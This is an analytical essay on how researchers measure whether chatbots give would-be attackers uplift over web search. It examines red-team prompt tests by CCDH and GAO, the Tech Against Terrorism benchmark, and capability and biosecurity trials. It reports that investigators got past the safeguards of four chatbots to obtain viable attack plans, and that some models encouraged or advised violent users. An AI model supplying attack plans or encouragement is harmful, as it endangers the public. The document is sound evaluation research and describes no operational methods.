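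The researchers should let people try several times and record every mistake, who noticed it and whether the person corrected it. If a chatbot can replace some practice, its users should need fewer attempts to succeed. The task must also be one that people often fail even with good instructions, because otherwise the chatbot has no room to improve their results. Laboratory trials of practical skill come closest to this design.

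### Success as a chain of stages

A simple calculation shows how much better information can achieve when other obstacles remain. Suppose a plot succeeds only if the plotter gets the right information, obtains the materials and carries out the plan. In an invented example, the chances of managing these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If the stages are independent, the chance of success is their product:

*0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036, or 3.6%*

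A chatbot that raises the chance of getting the right information to 90% raises the chance of success from 3.6% to 5.4%, which is 1.5 times as high but only 1.8 percentage points more. Even perfect information could not raise it above 6%, because the plotter would still have to obtain the materials and carry out the plan.

The possible gain also depends on how good the plotter's information already was. If he had a 0.95 chance of getting this stage right, his overall chance of success was 5.7%, and perfect information could multiply that by only about 1.05. If the chance at this stage is *p*, better information can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/*p*. People who stress how many manuals are online imply that *p* is already high, while those who stress how bad many of them are think it is lower. Neither Stenersen nor Gill and colleagues estimate *p*.

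The calculation assumes that changing one stage doesn't affect the others, which is often false. Someone with better information may make fewer mistakes when carrying out the plan. If the chatbot raised the third figure from 0.2 to 0.3 as well, the chance of success would be 8.1%, or 2.25 times the original. But people with better information may also attempt plans that are too ambitious. If the new plan halved the chance of obtaining the materials and left execution at 0.2, the chance of success would fall from the original 3.6% to 2.7%.

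Another problem is that people who are good at finding information are probably also better at the other two stages. The table splits the plotters into two equal groups whose averages match the original example.

| | Information | Materials | Execution | Success | Success with perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable half | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 15.75% | 17.5% |
| Less capable half | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15% | 0.5% |
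| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.95% | 9.0% |

Multiplying the averages gives 3.6%, but the true success rate is 7.95%, because most successes come from people who are good at everything. The calculation also exaggerates how much information helps. Perfect information multiplies the success rate by about 1.13 here, compared with 1.67 in the original example, because most of the people who could use it already have it.

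Plotters can also go back a stage. Someone who can't obtain what one plan requires may look for a different plan, and a chatbot could make each new search quicker. The three-stage calculation allows only one attempt, so it leaves out both this time saving and the risk that a longer plot gives the police more time to discover it.

### Simple attacks and complex weapons

Information is rarely the obstacle in a simple attack, because most adults already know how to hurt somebody with everyday objects. Gill and colleagues found that people who used primitive methods were significantly less likely to have learned online. Among those who plotted attacks, people who used or planned to use explosive devices had 3.34 times the odds of having learned online compared with other plotters. For complex weapons, information is harder to find and judge, but materials and practical skill are also harder to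 get.

The two kinds of attack can therefore look very different depending on whether one measures uplift as a ratio or a difference. Suppose the three chances for a simple attack are 0.98, 0.9 and 0.5, for a success rate of 44.1%. Perfect information raises this to 45%, or 1.02 times the original rate. For a complex weapon, suppose the chances are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, for a success rate of 0.05%. A chatbot that raises the first chance from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the success rate to 0.15%.

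In 1,000 attempts of each kind, the chatbot would add nine successful simple attacks and one successful complex attack. The complex attack might kill more people than the nine simple ones combined. But a complex attack is much harder to attempt, so there would probably be far fewer than 1,000 attempts at one.

Even a simple attack may require some planning if the target has guards. A chatbot is more likely to contribute to such an attack by helping someone choose a target or encouraging him to act than by explaining a method. A test that checks only the accuracy of its technical answers would miss both effects.

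## Prompt tests with no comparison group

A prompt test is the most direct way to find out what a chatbot would tell a would-be attacker. Researchers pose as one, send harmful requests to chatbots and grade the answers. They often report a compliance rate, the share of these requests that a chatbot answers instead of refusing. Prompt tests need no volunteers or control arm, so they cost much less than trials. In three prompt tests published between 2024 and 2026, researchers asked for help with terrorism or similar violence and obtained a great deal of harmful material, but none of the three teams measured what the same person could have found without a chatbot.

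### What the researchers did

Gabriel Weimann, who studies terrorists' use of the internet, and several co-authors published an early test in January 2024. They sent more than 2,000 prompts to five platforms and got what they asked for about half the time. Developers have since replaced the models they tested, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, published a test, run with CNN, that covered ten chatbots and 18 scenarios. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the scenarios reflected a range of real attacks in the United States and the European Union, including school shootings and knife attacks. GMA News' *Happy (and safe) shooting!* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. The chatbots helped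 in about 75% of responses, and eight of the ten helped in more than half of theirs.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, attempted a harder task in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November. Its investigators tried to get enough information from each chatbot to plan a whole attack. They tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used platforms as of April 2026. After consulting experts, they chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. GAO calls the platforms A to D, so readers cannot tell which company's chatbot produced which plan.

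Safeguards activated on all four platforms, but the investigators got past them all. Each platform generated a plan in less than 12 hours, although GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO judged the plans "largely viable," although some responses included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date did not match a scheduled event. The investigators changed some of their checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, a lower standard than whether the attack would succeed.

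In GAO's results, only the two platforms that produced bombing plans proposed exact dates, so the date that matched no event must have come from one of them. But Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work, gave a more alarming account in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), where he said that these platforms were "free of hallucinations", meaning that they invented nothing.

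### The same compliance rate with very different uplift

Suppose a chatbot gives useful answers to 75 of 100 harmful requests. If a search engine answers 74 of those 75 equally well, the chatbot adds one useful answer. If the search engine answers only 15 of them equally well, the chatbot adds 60. The compliance rate in a prompt test would be 75% in both cases.

The table adds an invented third case, a stricter chatbot that refuses most requests.

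| | Requests answered usefully | Of these, search answers equally well | Added by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search is nearly as good | 75 | 74 | 1 |
| Search is much worse | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| Stricter chatbot | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The stricter chatbot has by far the lowest compliance rate, but it adds 15 times as many answers as the chatbot in the first row. Ranking the two by compliance rate would therefore put them in the wrong order for uplift. This could easily happen if a developer trained its chatbot to refuse requests that sound violent but overlooked technical requests that sound innocent.

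Changes in the compliance rate are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the first row improves its safeguards, and the rate falls from 75% to 40%, which removes 35 answers. Users with a search engine lose at most one of those 35 answers, because search still gives them the other 34. In the second row, the same improvement could remove up to 35 answers that they cannot get elsewhere.

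CCDH's figure is also about 75%, and its results would look the same whether the chatbots added almost nothing or a great deal. The testers posed as boys, which makes the comparison even harder. A 13-year-old may be worse than an adult at finding and judging information with a search engine, so a chatbot might help him more. To measure this, researchers would need a baseline for people of that age, and an ethics board would be very unlikely to let them recruit children.

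Counting answers also gives every request the same weight. The plan could depend on the one answer that only the chatbot provides, while the other 60 could be trivial. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, has built a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers with web search. This supplies the missing baseline, but it does not show whether the answers improve anyone's performance.

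In one of CCDH's tests, DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a weapon with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" A search engine rarely provides such encouragement, but an extremist forum might offer just as much. The test also can't show how the message would affect a boy who is really angry, because the tester was only pretending to be.

### What GAO's 12 hours can be compared with

GAO says on its summary page that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This claim of uplift is plausible, since combining scattered material may be what chatbots do best. The 12-hour figure comes from GAO's test, but GAO did not measure how long the same work takes without a chatbot.

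In a fair comparison, similar investigators would work on the same scenarios with the same outside sources and a search engine instead of the chatbot. If they needed 15 hours, the chatbot would have saved three, but if they needed three weeks, the claim on the summary page would be right. The 12 hours cover only generating the plans. A plotter would need more time to check a plan as carefully as GAO did, and he could not ask GAO's experts.

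Another difficulty is that the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience, as well as the platforms' responses, to put the plans together, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). In an invented example, the chatbot supplied 12 of a plan's 20 important details and the investigators supplied the other 8. A reader who doesn't know which details came from where can make two opposite mistakes.

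Suppose investigators use a chatbot to write an attack plan with 20 details, 12 from the chatbot and 8 from the investigators. A reader may credit the chatbot with all 20 and overestimate its contribution. Even the 12 may not be uplift, because the investigators might have found 11 of them with a search engine. The reader may also assume that a beginner would have ended up with the same plan. But a beginner using the same chatbot who could not supply the other 8 details, or could not tell good answers from bad ones, would have ended up with a plan that did not work.

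The investigators' skill could also have hidden uplift. People who plan simulated attacks for a living may need little help, while a beginner might gain a lot from being able to ask questions. The test therefore does not reliably show whether beginners get more or less uplift than professionals.

### The companies' objections

GAO invited all four companies to comment and printed their replies in its report. Anthropic, which makes Claude, questioned whether the test showed that AI offered any advantage over ordinary internet searches. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that the company objected to the lack of a baseline without a model, which meant that GAO had no measure of uplift. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation.

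That reasonably explains why GAO did not run such a comparison. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to describe how people could use commercially available AI for malicious purposes, which does not require a control group. But the summary page claims a speed advantage, and if measuring one was out of scope, GAO's test gave it no basis for that claim.

GAO accepted Anthropic's other criticisms. It agreed that the tests captured a single point in time, were too few for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons between platforms. A comparison would have been unfair in any case, because two platforms were tested on bombings and the other two on the electrical grid.

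OpenAI argued that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from information that came from the investigators, outside research or GAO's own analysis, and it asked GAO to clarify where the details originated. GAO pointed to additional information in its description of its methods. It also replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack, and that GAO's purpose was to examine how people could misuse commercial AI.

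This reply defends the finding that ChatGPT's safeguards failed, but it does not show how much of the plan came from ChatGPT. OpenAI could partly work this out because it had reviewed 325 of the chatbot's responses, but only GAO could say what its investigators had added.

GAO sensibly withheld its prompts so that nobody could use them to repeat the experiment, but this also prevents independent researchers from putting the same questions to a search engine for comparison. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for any additional detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. With enough detail, it could also run the comparison that it criticised GAO for omitting.

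### Who gains from the answer

Hassan, who is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress, wants legislation and has said she will look into requiring more rigorous safety testing. The case for imposing new duties on chatbot developers is weaker if a search engine would have helped an attacker just as much, so the companies have an interest in the size of the uplift.

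Hassan has an interest too, since large uplift would strengthen her case.

Anthropic's interest in the answer does not make its objection wrong, but the objection shows only that GAO's test leaves the size of the uplift unknown. A company that argues the uplift is small needs a measured baseline as much as GAO does. Yet the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI do not commit them to measuring one for conventional terrorism. A trial in which some people planned with a chatbot and others with search alone would do more to settle the question than either side's letters.

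### Why a test of safeguards needs no baseline

Prompt tests are good for checking whether a chatbot does what its developer promised, and this doesn't require a comparison group. Similarly, a shop that sells alcohol to a 13-year-old has broken the rules even if the shop next door would have sold him the same bottle, so an inspector can test it without checking other shops.

OpenAI's rules for its models are of this kind. In its response to GAO, the company cited its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and said that models should refuse to help when the context indicates illicit intent, "even if the same information would be appropriate in another context". A model can break this rule by repeating information found in every public library. How much harm results is a separate question that requires a counterfactual.

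Safeguards can also be worth testing when current uplift is small. If a company's chatbot gives harmful answers that add little to what a search engine provides, the weakness in its safeguards may matter much more once the company uses them with a more capable model. A developer who waited for evidence of uplift before testing the safeguards would find the weakness too late.

However, different prompt tests measure different things about safeguards. Weimann and CCDH counted how often chatbots gave harmful responses. GAO asked whether a determined user could eventually get what he wanted. A chatbot that rarely gives harmful responses can still give one to a user who keeps trying.

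OpenAI said that three of ChatGPT's responses to GAO fell short of its policies. If all three were among the 325 that it reviewed, more than 99% of those responses met the company's own standard, and yet GAO obtained the information it was after. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 responses is harmful is:

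*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%*

Responses within a conversation are not really independent, so the figure is only illustrative. But it shows how OpenAI could point to many refusals and safer answers while Walsh could say of the same kind of record that "those safeguards didn't work". For a dangerous request, the second measure is usually more relevant, because one useful answer may be enough.

GAO's four successes in four tests establish that someone could get past the safeguards on each of these platforms at the time, since a single success is enough to show that. They are weaker evidence about how often a determined user would succeed. Even if the four tests were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 40% to 100%. They were not a random sample, because the same agency's investigators ran all of them on the most popular platforms.

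Such results also go out of date quickly. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI sent the requests behind the 325 responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported that the newer model generally refused more often and suggested safer alternatives.

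A replay like this legitimately compares two sets of safeguards, but it probably makes the new set look better than it is. The investigators wrote their requests in response to the old model's answers, and they would have written different ones if they had been using Astra. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and GAO's report contains no independent check of the result.

A chatbot's refusals are only one kind of safeguard. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended, and that two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO's auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said GAO had used paid US accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. If so, GAO's results may not apply to the accounts that SpaceXAI watches more closely.

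### Conclusions that fit the tests, and conclusions that do not

GAO's tests support its main finding that all four platforms produced information someone could use in an attack after investigators got past their safeguards. CCDH's tests also support its finding that eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. In a GAO video interview quoted by FedScoop, Walsh said that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", which fairly describes safeguards that failed on every platform. Homeland Security News Wire is also careful, calling the safeguards a weak defence and adding that how much this matters depends on the other defences behind them.

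GAO is less careful elsewhere. It opens its report by claiming that AI is empowering less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge, but its test involved professional investigators. It also concluded, in a passage quoted by Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), that misuse of the technology is "a growing risk to national and economic security". Showing that a risk is growing requires measuring it at least twice, but GAO tested each platform during a single spring. The risk may well be growing, since models have become much more capable, but this test is not evidence of it.

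Walsh also went beyond the evidence when he told Cybernews that AI is "making it easier for us to do terrible things to each other". "Easier" is a comparison, and GAO had nothing to compare the chatbots with. GAO's claim that it could have caused grave harm by carrying out the plans is better supported, because it depends only on whether the plans would work. But that claim doesn't show that the chatbots made harm easier, since a good plan put together in a library could also cause grave harm.

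Much of the confusion comes from the word "help". Headlines saying that chatbots helped researchers plot attacks are right in the sense that the chatbots gave some assistance, as a shop assistant does by showing a customer where the bread is. Many readers will understand them to mean that the researchers would have failed or taken much longer without the chatbots, which prompt tests don't show.

Hassan's response to the report contains the same ambiguity. She predicted that unless Congress acts, somebody will eventually use AI "to plan and carry out a major attack". She may well be right, but the prediction could come true even if chatbots provided no uplift, because as more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more attackers will have used them too. Benson made the same argument about the internet.

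## Tests that compare chatbot answers with web search

Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark is the main attempt so far to build a search baseline into a terrorism test. The organisation published a pilot in July 2026 and a second edition in October. In the pilot, researchers sent harmful requests to chatbots and tried to establish what a search engine would have given the same user.

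### How the comparison works

According to Adam Hadley, the organisation's executive director, researchers take a request and have an AI agent (a program that can carry out a series of steps on its own) run the equivalent web searches. The agent collects what a competent person would find in public sources in a comparable time. The researchers then grade the difference between this material and the chatbot's answer. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also check whether the answer is accurate.

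Suppose the request is for advice on growing tomatoes on a shady balcony. The chatbot's answer contains ten useful points, and the agent finds seven of them on gardening websites. An ordinary prompt test would credit the chatbot with all ten points, but this procedure credits it only with the three the agent didn't find.

If one of those three points is false, the chatbot deserves credit for only two. Hadley accepts this in principle, but the accuracy check he describes covers only the most dangerous weapons. On any other topic, a grader who doesn't check the chatbot's claims could mistake an invented one for uplift, because a search engine is unlikely to find it.

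### What the pilot found

The researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the pilot, 57% were full refusals. Another 15% began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Around a third of all responses gave "usable uplift" beyond what a user could easily find by web search.

The researchers asked each question once, in English, without following up. They covered only 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse they had identified.

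Hadley reports separately that 15 of the 27 models produced at least one output on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information, and nine produced technically accurate content that someone could act on. But a model needed only one such output to count among the 15. The researchers graded about 92 responses per model across all topics, so those 15 models could have produced 15 such outputs in total or several hundred.

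It is unclear whether the researchers compared every response with search or only some. The press release gives the one-third figure as a share of all responses, which suggests they compared every response that wasn't a refusal. But Hadley introduces the search procedure as a test of one objection and follows it only with the results on weapons. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes the same third simply as responses with "usable content".

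The numbers give some reason for doubt. If 57% of responses were full refusals, a third of all responses is about three-quarters of the remaining 43%. Search would then have fallen short of about three-quarters of the responses that weren't full refusals.

The compliance rates make this look even less likely. The researchers wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the user's stated purpose. The models complied with 17% of requests in one version and 42% in another. If the third version fell between these two and all three were equally common, average compliance was between 25% and 34%. The one-third of responses with uplift was therefore about as high as the share that complied, which would mean that search matched almost none of the compliant answers. That would be surprising, given how much instruction Stenersen and the US Department of Justice found long before chatbots.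 Either the search was weak, or the one-third figure is not based on a full comparison with search.

### How hard the agent searches

The "comparable time" allowed for searching largely determines the result. A chatbot answers in seconds, which is barely enough for a person to read one page of search results. The table shows how a hypothetical answer with ten useful points would fare under different time limits.

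| Time allowed for searching | Points found by search | Points only the chatbot supplied |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 2 | 8 |
| One hour | 7 | 3 |
| One day | 9 | 1 |

Most of the measured uplift is time saved when the time limit is one minute, but it is mostly information that even a patient person would miss when the limit is one day. The one-day result matters more for an attacker who has months to prepare, and the one-minute result for someone who might lose interest after an hour. Hadley doesn't give the limit his team used. Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting results for several limits.

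An AI agent is also a doubtful stand-in for a beginner. It can search with the right technical terms, read dozens of pages in a few minutes and keep going when a beginner might get bored. It would therefore probably find more than a beginner, and the benchmark would underestimate how much a beginner gains from a chatbot. The agent also combines what it finds into one collection, so if chatbots help mainly by combining scattered material, as GAO claimed, the baseline already includes much of that help.

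But the agent could also make the uplift look too large. If it runs on a model with safeguards, it may refuse to search for dangerous material or leave it out of the collection. The test would then count information that anyone could have found as uplift from the chatbot. The researchers could check for both errors by giving a sample of harmless requests to beginners with a search engine and comparing what they find with what the agent finds.

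The baseline includes manuals and forum posts only if the agent finds them in its searches. A chatbot could therefore get credit for repeating a manual the attacker already owns or an answer he could have got in a closed forum. How much this matters depends on the quality of those sources, which Stenersen found to be uneven.

### Who grades the difference

In a careful comparison, graders would not know which text came from the chatbot. This is hard because chatbots tend to write in neat numbered steps, while search results come as fragments from different pages. Graders may also mistake neat formatting for better content. Researchers could reduce these problems by rewriting both texts in the same format, although this would also remove any real advantage of clear presentation. At least two graders should judge the same answers independently, so that readers can see how often they agree.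 Hadley's description does not mention blinding or agreement between graders.

Software probably did most of the grading in the second edition, judging by the cost he gives. In CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, he says the benchmark cost $500. If that paid for the whole second edition, with 162 models and 627 questions each, it comes to about half a cent per response. If he meant $500 per model, it comes to about 80 cents per response, which would still hardly pay an expert to read each one. Grading by software is reasonable for 100,000 responses, but only if the researchers check a sample against the judgement of human experts.

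Small grading errors can have a large effect on a result such as "15 of 27 models". Suppose each model gave 20 answers about weapons and a search engine could have matched all of them, so that the true uplift was zero. If graders wrongly judged 4% of the answers to go beyond search, the chance that a given model had at least one such answer would be:

*1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56, or 56%*

About 15 of the 27 models would then appear to exceed the threshold only because of grading errors. The example is invented, and such errors are less likely to explain the nine models with accurate, usable content. But it shows why a count of models with "at least one" such output means little without the graders' error rate.

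### The second edition

The October edition was much larger. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models with 627 questions and ranked 134 of the models. ENTER.CO's Spanish-language article *IA y terrorismo* reports that the researchers put more than 200 requests to each model in three versions, which fits LBC's figure, since 209 requests in three versions make 627 questions.

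A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. The score measures how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on more severe subjects. Of the 134 models, 81 failed. Another 51 gave useful advice, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), and only two, both from Anthropic, passed.

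It is unclear whether Tech Against Terrorism kept the search comparison in its second edition. CBS News, LBC and The National describe a test of refusals and do not mention web search. CBS News quotes the organisation as saying that it tests whether a model provides the requested material, "not whether a person could act on it". A model can provide that material even if the same text is the first result on Google. Unless the organisation confirms that it compared the answers with search, the second edition is best read as a large prompt test that does not measure uplift.

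In one of its results, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, scored 97, while a copy with the safety training removed scored about 3. The copy clearly refuses very little. But the score does not show that a small, two-year-old model gives better answers than a search engine, and Hadley notes that removing safety training can make a model perform worse. A search comparison would be especially useful for models like this, because once a model rarely refuses, its uplift depends largely on the quality of its answers.

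The results of the two editions are also hard to compare. In the pilot, models complied with 17% of requests from users who openly stated a harmful purpose. In the second edition, three months later, they gave such users usable answers 1.9% of the time. The pilot's average included two models without safety training, which complied with 89% and 100% of all requests, while the 1.9% covers only standard models, according to BNT's Bulgarian-language report *Колко лесно могат да бъдат заобиколени защитите на изкуствения интелект срещу тероризъм?* (2026). If those two complied with openly harmful requests at the same rates, they account for 7 of the 17 percentage points, and the other 25 models complied about 11% of the time. The remaining fall from 11% to 1.9% could be due to better safeguards, different questions or stricter grading.

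### From a better answer to a more capable person

Even a perfect comparison with search would only show how good the answers are, not how much they help people. In the chemical part of the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, for example, expert-level instruction did not produce material uplift. People may overlook the best part of an answer, misunderstand it or fail to ask the right question. The benchmark's researchers wrote the questions, so they supplied some of the knowledge that a beginner might lack.

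Conversely, an answer that adds nothing to search could still help someone who would have given up on confusing websites, so comparing answers can understate uplift as well as overstate it. These comparisons are most useful for choosing which topics to test in trials with people, since they cost far less than trials and can cover hundreds of requests. If search matches a chatbot's answers on one topic but falls far short on another, researchers should usually run the trial on the second.

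### Whether small nudges compound

Hadley thinks chatbots may help people who radicalise themselves a little at a time, by correcting a misunderstanding, sharpening a reason for choosing a target or simply offering encouragement. He writes that these small nudges compound over a long exchange. He thinks people who say "it was all on the internet anyway" misunderstand this kind of help, because they imagine a single decisive paragraph that turns someone who can't build a weapon into someone who can.

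Several conversations with a chatbot could plausibly have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. If each of 20 conversations raised the chance that a person attempts an attack by 2% of its current value, the chance after all 20 would be 1.02²⁰, or about 1.49, times what it was at the start. A test of any single conversation would probably miss so small an effect.

Nudges can also lower the chance. If ten of the conversations raise it by 2% and ten lower it by 2%, it ends up almost unchanged. In the second edition, according to CBS News, an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B suggested a mental health professional when asked about radicalising someone, while the version without safety training praised the user's candour and gave advice. Whether nudges increase or reduce the danger overall may therefore depend on the model.

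Encouragement from a chatbot counts as uplift only if the person would not have received similar encouragement elsewhere. Web search is the wrong baseline here, because the likely alternative is an extremist forum, a friend or nobody. A lonely person might gain a great deal, while a member of an active group might gain nothing.

Hadley also regards every figure in the pilot as a lower bound, because the researchers asked each question only once. That makes sense for safeguards, which persistent users are more likely to get past, but not necessarily for uplift over search. Someone who would spend an hour talking to a chatbot could spend that hour searching and following up on what they found. The chatbot's advantage might grow over the hour, as Hadley expects, or it might shrink as the person finds more by searching.

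Researchers could test the compounding argument by following people through many sessions of a difficult but harmless project, such as learning to repair radios. One group would use only a search engine, another would also have a chatbot that gives plain information, and a third would have a search engine and a chatbot that both informs and encourages them. If the effects of encouragement compound, the gap between the second and third groups should widen with each session. If encouragement gives only a single boost, the gap should appear early and then stay about the same. Such a study could show whether a chatbot helps people persist with a harmless project, which is very different from being willing to kill.

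Simulated conversations could cover radicalisation itself without putting anyone at risk. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes one such benchmark, which the organisation is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation. The benchmark can test whether chatbots become more encouraging as a conversation goes on, but not how a real person would react, because a program plays the user.

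In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, argues that incremental gains from AI can add up to new capabilities. This supports the part of Hadley's argument about skill, but not the part about resolve, since these men had already joined an armed group. The interviews had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much the fighters would have learned without AI.

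### Comparing models with human experts

Researchers can compare a chatbot with a human expert instead of a search engine, but the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose an expert scores 90 on a task, a chatbot 88 and a beginner with a search engine 85. The chatbot is nearly as good as the expert, but it could raise the beginner's score by only about 3 points. On another task, the expert scores 90, the chatbot 50 and the beginner with a search engine 10. The chatbot is far worse than the expert, but it could raise the beginner's score by 40 points.

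Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) is a loose example of this approach outside biology. The company tested whether models could locate and identify people from photographs and online posts, and whether they could write guidance software for simulated drones. It acknowledges that "we do not measure uplift directly". No human experts did the same tasks, so any comparisons the company made came from other sources.

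| Task | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs | Median error of 37 km | 151 km for the best players of a geography game, with different images |
| Locating people from their posts | Median error of 20 km | 727 km for always guessing New York City |
| Linking accounts that belong to one person | 11 minutes | 2.5 hours, the estimated time to read the material |
| Guiding a simulated drone | Hits on 20% of launches | Nothing |

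The first three results come from Mythos Preview and the last from Opus 5, both Anthropic models. The photograph test comes closest to a comparison with experts. Mythos Preview had a smaller median error on 6,000 photographs than the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where an image was taken. But the players' results came from another study, in which they saw street scenes and could look around, while the models saw single photographs of much more varied places. Someone without a chatbot could also use reverse image search, which Anthropic did not let the models use.

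Always guessing New York City is a sensible baseline for checking whether a model has learned anything from the posts, but it is a very weak substitute for a human baseline. At least one of the six models placed 135 people within a kilometre of their estimated homes. The company found that 95 of them had revealed their location by mentioning details such as a street, a named venue or a university hall. A patient person with a search engine could probably have located many of them too, in which case the model mainly saved time.

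Saving time can still matter. Anthropic argues that although much information about people is already available, the cost of an analyst's labour has protected them from surveillance. In the account-linking test, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to process material that a person would need 2.5 hours just to read. But the company did not measure how accurately a person would have done the job, or how quickly someone could have done it by searching for names and skipping the rest. The test also used posts generated by a model.

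In the drone test, Opus 5 hit the target on 20% of 540 simulated launches, while the weakest model hit it on 0.7%. This shows a clear difference between models, but not whether either model wrote better software than an amateur could have written with a search engine, because the test didn't include any amateurs.

Anthropic regards the drone results as a floor, since the models worked alone and a human partner could have corrected some of their mistakes. That is reasonable as an estimate of what a person and a model could achieve together. But someone who can correct a model's guidance software may also be able to write much of it without the model, and a beginner who gains more from the model may not notice its mistakes.

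## Controlled trials on written plans and knowledge questions

Biosecurity researchers have run several trials that compare people with and without a chatbot on paper tasks, in which participants write plans or answer questions without handling anything dangerous. Two trials published in early 2024 found no statistically significant uplift. Some later trials found large uplift, but the tasks and scoring had changed along with the chatbots.

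### RAND's teams of planners

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest describe a trial they ran for RAND, an American research organisation. Teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for four scenarios, with seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. The main comparison had 12 teams. In each scenario, one control team had only the internet, and two other teams also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. No team could use printed material, the dark web or sources in other languages, so the control teams had less to work with than a determined attacker would.

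Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9, discussed them and then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues calculated each plan's viability score by multiplying its biological and operational scores and taking the square root. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5, because good logistics cannot make up for unworkable biology.

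The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 64% of the time. Based on the team scores in the report, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (chatbot minus control) is roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. This is fair evidence against a large benefit from these chatbots, but a gain of 0.8 points, nearly a quarter of the control teams' average, would still fit the data.

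Twelve teams are too few to support Mouton and colleagues' conclusion that planning such an attack was beyond what chatbots could help with at the time, especially as one chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely, but one team thought the time spent checking its answers might have cancelled out its benefits.

The results of three extra teams show how much scores depended on the people. Two of the teams knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. No similar team worked without a chatbot, so nobody knows whether the chatbots helped them. The third team was highly experienced with chatbots and got the best score, but judging from its chat logs, it seems to have succeeded in biology by reading academic papers carefully. The experts also didn't formally discuss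 its plan, a step that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The researchers concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered more than its access to a chatbot. This is a serious problem with only four control teams. If one of them had included a better biologist and scored 2 points higher as a result, the control average would have risen by 0.5 points, more than twice the measured difference.

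### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. In a session of up to five hours, participants completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Experts who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

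| Average gain with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier. The gain in completeness may come partly from chatbots producing long answers, while people don't always write down everything they find.

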